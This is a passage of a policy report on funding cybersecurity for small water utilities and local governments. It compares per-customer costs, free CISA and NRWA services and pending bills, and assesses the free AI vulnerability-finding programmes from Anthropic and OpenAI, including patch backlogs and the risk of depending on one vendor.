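| City | 100,000 | 250,000 | $1.50 | $0.13 |

The town's customers would pay 100 times as much as the city's for the same programme. Much of the cost is fixed, because a response plan or training course costs about the same to prepare for three pumps as for 30.

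In practice the city would spend more than the town, because it has more sites to protect and New York requires more of systems its size. But if it spent ten times as much, $1.5 million a year, each customer would pay only $15. It would have to spend $15 million a year for its customers to pay as much as the town's.

The $150,000 figure is also an upper estimate, and a town with a few pumps might need far less. If it met the rules for a tenth of that, each customer would pay $15 a year, which few would notice. Customers would notice the full $150 a year, and it would be hardest on the poorest households, because utilities often charge every home the same fixed fee.

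At the upper estimate, New York's largest possible grant of $150,000 would cover the smallest system's costs for one year, and from the second year its customers would pay the full $114. The state grants for local governments also give only temporary help.

New York's rules would not apply to the town with 1,000 connections, because it serves fewer than 3,300 people. The threshold spares its customers a high bill but leaves its pumps exposed. A better rule for such towns would require only the cheapest and most important protections, starting with making controllers unreachable from the internet. If a fix like Algonac's cost the town the same $8,850, that would be $8.85 per connection, paid once.

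Pooling could cut the cost of the rest. Together, a hundred towns with 1,000 connections each have as many customers as the city. They could not match its $1.50 a year, because each town would still have its own equipment to secure, but they could share a response plan template, a training course and a monitoring contract. A state or a rural water association would have to organise this, since a town with no security staff is unlikely to bring the others together itself.

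### Free scanning and monitoring

For utilities that sign up, CISA scans internet-facing systems for free and regularly sends a list of known flaws. The service needs no matching funds, purchasing process or equipment, so it avoids most of the obstacles that kept small communities out of the grant programmes.

CISA's scan may still miss the weakness that mattered in Algonac. A utility has to tell CISA which internet addresses to scan, and a cellular modem that a contractor installed years ago may not be on its list. The scan report also helps only if someone can act on it. Staff may not know how to fix a controller without stopping the water, and the contractor may charge for the visit.

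CISA's records would allow a better evaluation than most security programmes get. Each utility's first scan provides a baseline, and similar utilities that joined later could serve as the comparison group. The evaluation should report results separately for utilities with and without technical staff, since a free report probably helps those with staff more.

The NRWA, which opposed the 2023 order, is now testing its view that small systems need help more than rules. In August 2026 it launched the Water Watch Center with DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers. The centre pays security companies to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise on defence, at no charge to the utilities. It was working in 26 states by November (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

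Uptake is small so far. More than 100 systems had contacted the centre, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). That is less than 0.1% of the country's water and sewage utilities, though many of those are not rural. Some of the systems that made contact may only have asked for information. The centre was only three months old, but it had opened just after the summer's attacks, when interest was probably at its highest. Its biggest advantage is that the NRWA already knows the rural utilities it is trying to recruit.

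Federal grants do less for the smallest water systems. EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather, an average of almost $1.2 million each. Only systems serving more than 10,000 people are eligible. A large utility can make good use of a grant that size, but it could also have raised the money by adding a few dollars to each bill.

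### Two bills in Congress

The summer's attacks revived the argument in Washington. CISA (2026) urged utilities on July 30 to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible, but could not order them to. Earlier attacks had forced dozens of utilities to take systems offline, work by hand or suspend billing, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026).

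On August 10, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. It would let EPA require utilities to fix the weaknesses the agency identifies, and would make evaluations mandatory for large utilities. This would settle the question of authority that the 2023 lawsuit raised. TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late* adds that the bill would give EPA more money and tools for assessments. That would help EPA find weaknesses, but towns would still need money to fix them.

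A bill in the House, H.R. 2594, would instead base EPA's authority on standards from an industry-run body. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* compares this design with the electricity sector's. There, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts security standards, a federal commission approves them, and utilities that break them can be fined. AWWA was already calling for a similar system, overseen by EPA, in 2023.

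The advantage of the industry model is that people who run water plants would write the rules. They would know, for instance, that some older controllers don't use internet addresses, which AMWA had to point out to EPA. The risk is that large utilities, which can spare staff for committees, would write rules that suit themselves. The electricity sector's standards offer little guidance on small operators, because they mainly cover power stations and high-voltage lines and leave out many local distributors.

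Many Republicans doubt that a mandate is the answer. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, called the attacks "frightening" but argued that utilities needed more resources, because they "don't know what to ask for". Algonac's experience partly supports her argument. The city found $8,850 quickly once it had been attacked and a contractor had told it what to buy, so it seems to have lacked knowledge more than money. Money matters more for yearly costs such as monitoring.

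Like the grant bills, both will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes them. Some states may act first. Illinois lawmakers were working on their own rules in September (Shea, 2026, *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities*).

*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, proposes requiring large utilities to strengthen their defences, giving small ones hands-on help, and having the federal government support both. Cost per customer supports this division. A city can fund a full security programme with a charge its customers will barely notice, so a mandate without money is reasonable there. In a town of 1,000 connections, the same mandate would probably lead to either a large bill or a utility falsely certifying that it had complied.

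## Free AI security tools for state and local governments

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered governments free or cheap use of their AI models to find and repair security flaws. This gave small towns and utilities that could not afford a security programme another possible source of help. The offers are in-kind subsidies, like the free scans that CISA offers water utilities, except that the companies pay for them.

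### Who pays and who qualifies

Anthropic launched its programme in June. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes grants of prepaid credits for using the company's models. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that the company capped the programme at 100 members. Despite the GovTech headline, the credits cover only Anthropic's publicly available models. Mythos, its strongest model for security work, was then open only to selected organisations through a separate scheme, Project Glasswing.

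OpenAI followed in September with a much larger commitment, described in its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The commitment includes a pilot with the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC.

| Offer | Who pays | Who qualifies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic credits | Anthropic, up to $15 million in total | State, local, tribal and territorial governments, with possible extra places for large special districts | Up to $100,000 of credits each, workflow templates, weekly training |
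| OpenAI's Daybreak commitment | OpenAI, $1 billion worldwide | Utilities, governments, community banks, non-profits and others with few security resources | Subsidised use of its security models, training, technical support |
| Center for Internet Security pilot | OpenAI, as part of the $1 billion | A first group of public bodies and water systems | Use of the models, guided training, hands-on help |
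| Government discounts | The companies and the buyer | Governments at every level | 50% off usage from OpenAI, 40% off from Anthropic |

OpenAI's $1 billion equals what Congress authorised for four years of state and local grants, and the company wants recipients to use it within about six months. But recipients can spend it only on OpenAI's products and services, so a town cannot use it to pay a technician to install a patch.

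The federal government has offered less. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asked federal agencies to ease access to AI security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to S&P Global. The order also set up a channel for operators, the government and AI companies to coordinate repairs. It could not create new funding, because only Congress can do that.

### What the model does and what it leaves to the office

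A security model searches an organisation's code, settings or activity logs for anything an attacker could misuse, such as a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database. The model can then try to trigger the suspected flaws in a safe copy of the system, which removes many false alarms. It ranks the remaining flaws by how much harm they could do, and it may write a fix.

Anthropic also runs a free scanning service for open-source software, but users still need to check its reports. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that the reports arrive faster but may contain errors. Anthropic's staff do not review them first, and the company limits its liability to $1,000, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*.

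Once a fix exists, the operator's staff must do the rest:

1. They test it on a copy of the system, because a patch can break something else. Many small offices have no such copy.
2. They schedule downtime. A permit office can close its website overnight, but a water plant may have no convenient hour.
3. They back up the system and install the fix.
4. They check that the flaw is gone and that the service still works.

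AI can speed up parts of fixing security flaws, such as writing the tests, but somebody still has to approve the downtime and be there if the system fails to restart. The consulting firm Deloitte blames slow repairs at many agencies on lengthy testing and cautious chains of approval. Delays are worse for industrial equipment because operators often cannot take it offline, and known flaws can stay open for years.

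A town that buys all its software has little code of its own for an AI model to scan. Most of the flaws that affect state and local governments are in commercial and open-source products, as Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security explained in Quinlan's *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (2026). The town can only wait for the supplier's patch and install it. A model can still be used to check how the town has set up its systems and help decide which patch to install first. Code scanning is much more useful to states that write their own benefits or tax software.

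### Services offline for a patch

The PHP2Shell patches of October 2026 required a day of emergency work at many public bodies. Granicus, which supplies online services to governments, logged the problem at 9:42 a.m. Mountain time on October 21 and took several products offline. By 2:15 p.m. it was installing fixes. It knew of no breach and expected to restore everything within another 24 hours, according to *Granicus Restoring Government Services After Taking Them Offline Over Global PHP Vulnerability* (2026).

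*Fairfax City meetings go offline, as FBI warns of AI-detected vulnerabilities* (Woolsey, 2026) reports that the City of Fairfax in Virginia, a Granicus customer, lost online access to the videos and agendas of its public meetings. The city could only wait, and giving it free credits would not have shortened the outage. Faster testing at Granicus would have helped all the affected customers at once.

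The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had to do more of the work itself. It took government websites down as a precaution, and its technical teams then assessed each service separately to decide which could safely stay up (Connors, 2026, *Provincial government websites and some online services down amid 'global cybersecurity vulnerability'*).

In mid-November, many governments lost Microsoft email and file sharing in another run of outages. The companies' outages came from IT administration, not attacks, and nobody has shown that rushed patching caused them. Rose still advised governments to treat outages as a "new normal", because more disclosed flaws mean more maintenance.

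Rose counted about 4,274 published flaws in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026, and attributed the rise to more people and better AI tools searching at once. He estimated that attackers could not practically use about 90% of them, but an office still has to look at each one that affects its systems before deciding to leave it alone.

Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that flaws were easier to find than ever but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also considered repair the bottleneck.

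### A queue that only grows

Suppose a county office has one technician with 160 working hours a month, and each fix takes eight hours. The office can repair 20 flaws a month. If it learns of 60 new ones each month, its backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year.

If a county office learns of 60 flaws a month and repairs 20, its backlog grows by 40 a month. If a free AI tool finds another 60 a month and the office still repairs 20, the backlog grows by 100. If the technician needs 20 minutes to read each extra report, that takes 20 hours a month, the time for two or three repairs. The extra flaws existed before the tool found them, so finding them does not make the county less safe, but it helps only if some are more urgent than those the technician was already fixing.

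The table again uses 60 flaws a month, six of them dangerous, based on Rose's estimate that one in ten is practically exploitable. In the second row, the tool writes and confirms fixes, which cuts the technician's time to five hours per fix. In the third, it marks 15 flaws a month as urgent, including five of the six dangerous ones.

| What the tool does | Repairs a month | Dangerous flaws repaired a month | Dangerous flaws open after a year |
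|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the office works in order of arrival | 20 | 2.0 | 48 |
| Writes and confirms fixes | 32 | 3.2 | 34 |
| Ranks the flaws | 20 | 5.1 | 11 |
| Both | 32 | 5.4 | 7 |

Ranking flaws does far more good here than speed. The office repairs no more flaws than before, but the number of dangerous ones left open falls by more than three-quarters. The total backlog still reaches 480, so the programme would look useless if judged by that figure alone.

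Real rankings may be worse than the one in the example, because a model cannot rank a flaw on a server that nobody has listed. Many public bodies struggle to keep such lists, according to Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026). Ranking repairs also doesn't help with a flaw that has no patch yet. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a Google estimate that, on average, exploitation now begins seven days before the patch is available. To protect against such flaws, an office needs monitoring and fewer exposed systems, and a free code scanner provides neither.

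### The case for taking the help

The clearest advantage of the free tools is speed. By early October, about four months after the launch, Anthropic had given models and technical support to more than half of the states. The federal school cybersecurity pilot took far longer to pay out its money. Free credits also require no matching funds, unlike the state grants.

Small offices may benefit more from the expertise than from the credits. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Some rural towns have none, and Rose told Axios that the person in charge of IT might be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. Such towns could hardly afford to buy weekly training from a company's engineers, but the person in charge of IT may not have time to attend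 it.

The reported results are encouraging but come almost entirely from the companies. Anthropic said one state's security team found more than 40 flaws within hours, but the account does not include how many were serious or how many the state repaired. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) adds that a state's chief information officer credited Claude with a ransomware response that took eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days. Ransomware attacks vary so much that one fast response proves little. A more useful case is a federal team that used Mythos to find and patch a critical flaw in about two days, after human testers had missed it the month before. But that team had access to a model that the credits did not cover, and it surely had more staff than a town.

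After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. It reports that teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while water service continued, but it has not published how many utilities took part. The Center for Internet Security (2026) has promised guidance and lessons from its pilot, whose participants will vary in size and security experience. But because the pilot recruits through MS-ISAC, it could miss any towns that left over the membership fee.

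### What the help may cost later

Places in Anthropic's program have gone to governments that already have staff. If every recipient got the full $100,000, the $15 million would cover 150 governments. At least 26 would be states, leaving at most 124 places for some 90,000 local governments. Anthropic says the participants also include some of the largest localities and infrastructure operators. The best reason to include states is that they can pass the benefit on, as Tennessee did when it bought monitoring for its towns.

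Many states would probably have used AI anyway. A national survey of state technology chiefs, cited in Miller's *Cyberattackers are using AI. Local governments must, too* (2026), found that 23 states already used it in security work and 21 more planned to within a year. The company pays for the places, so giving one to these states costs the public nothing directly, but it leaves one fewer for towns that would never have bought the tool.

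The companies also have a commercial reason to offer free tools. Weeks after joining Anthropic's programme, California signed a deal giving all state agencies access to Claude at half price (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). The timing does not prove that the free credits led to the deal, since the two sides may already have been negotiating. Companies also charge for usage, so they earn more when an office scans more, even if it cannot fix what it finds.

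When free access ends, governments are left with workflows that depend on it. Suppose a county uses its $100,000 of credits in a year and wants to keep up the same usage. With Anthropic's 40% discount it would pay $60,000 a year, more than the $53,000 that the operator in the earlier model would sensibly spend on all its security. OpenAI's half-price offer runs until December 31, 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). If OpenAI then returned to its standard price, a government's bill for the same usage would double.

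Access can also stop without warning. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to Mythos and another model, Fable, after an order from the US government. By June 27 the government had let it restore Mythos to some organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (Guthrie County's *Anthropic Gets US Government’s Permission To Redeploy Its Mythos Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026), a reposted press story). The credits were for other models, so the recipients may not have been affected. But an office that depends on one company's model to fix flaws should be able to switch to another, and should keep its records of flaws and fixes in a form that any tool can read.

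### A fair test

The number of flaws found is the easiest result for a company to publish and the least useful. A fair test of these tools would use outside scans to measure how long dangerous flaws stay open on internet-facing systems after a patch becomes available. It should also count staff hours and unplanned downtime, because a tool that speeds up patching but breaks services may not be worth having.

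A programme with limited places can create a comparison group by choosing at random among eligible applicants. If 50% of governments without the tool still had a dangerous flaw unfixed after 30 days, compared with 30% of those with it, an evaluator would need a little over 90 governments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's group of up to 100 would therefore have been about large enough if the company had also followed 100 similar applicants that it turned away.

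A third group could receive the same value in technician hours instead of credits. If repair is the bottleneck, that group should do best, at least among governments with fewer than five security employees. Scans should continue for a year after the free access ends to see whether governments keep patching quickly once they have to pay.
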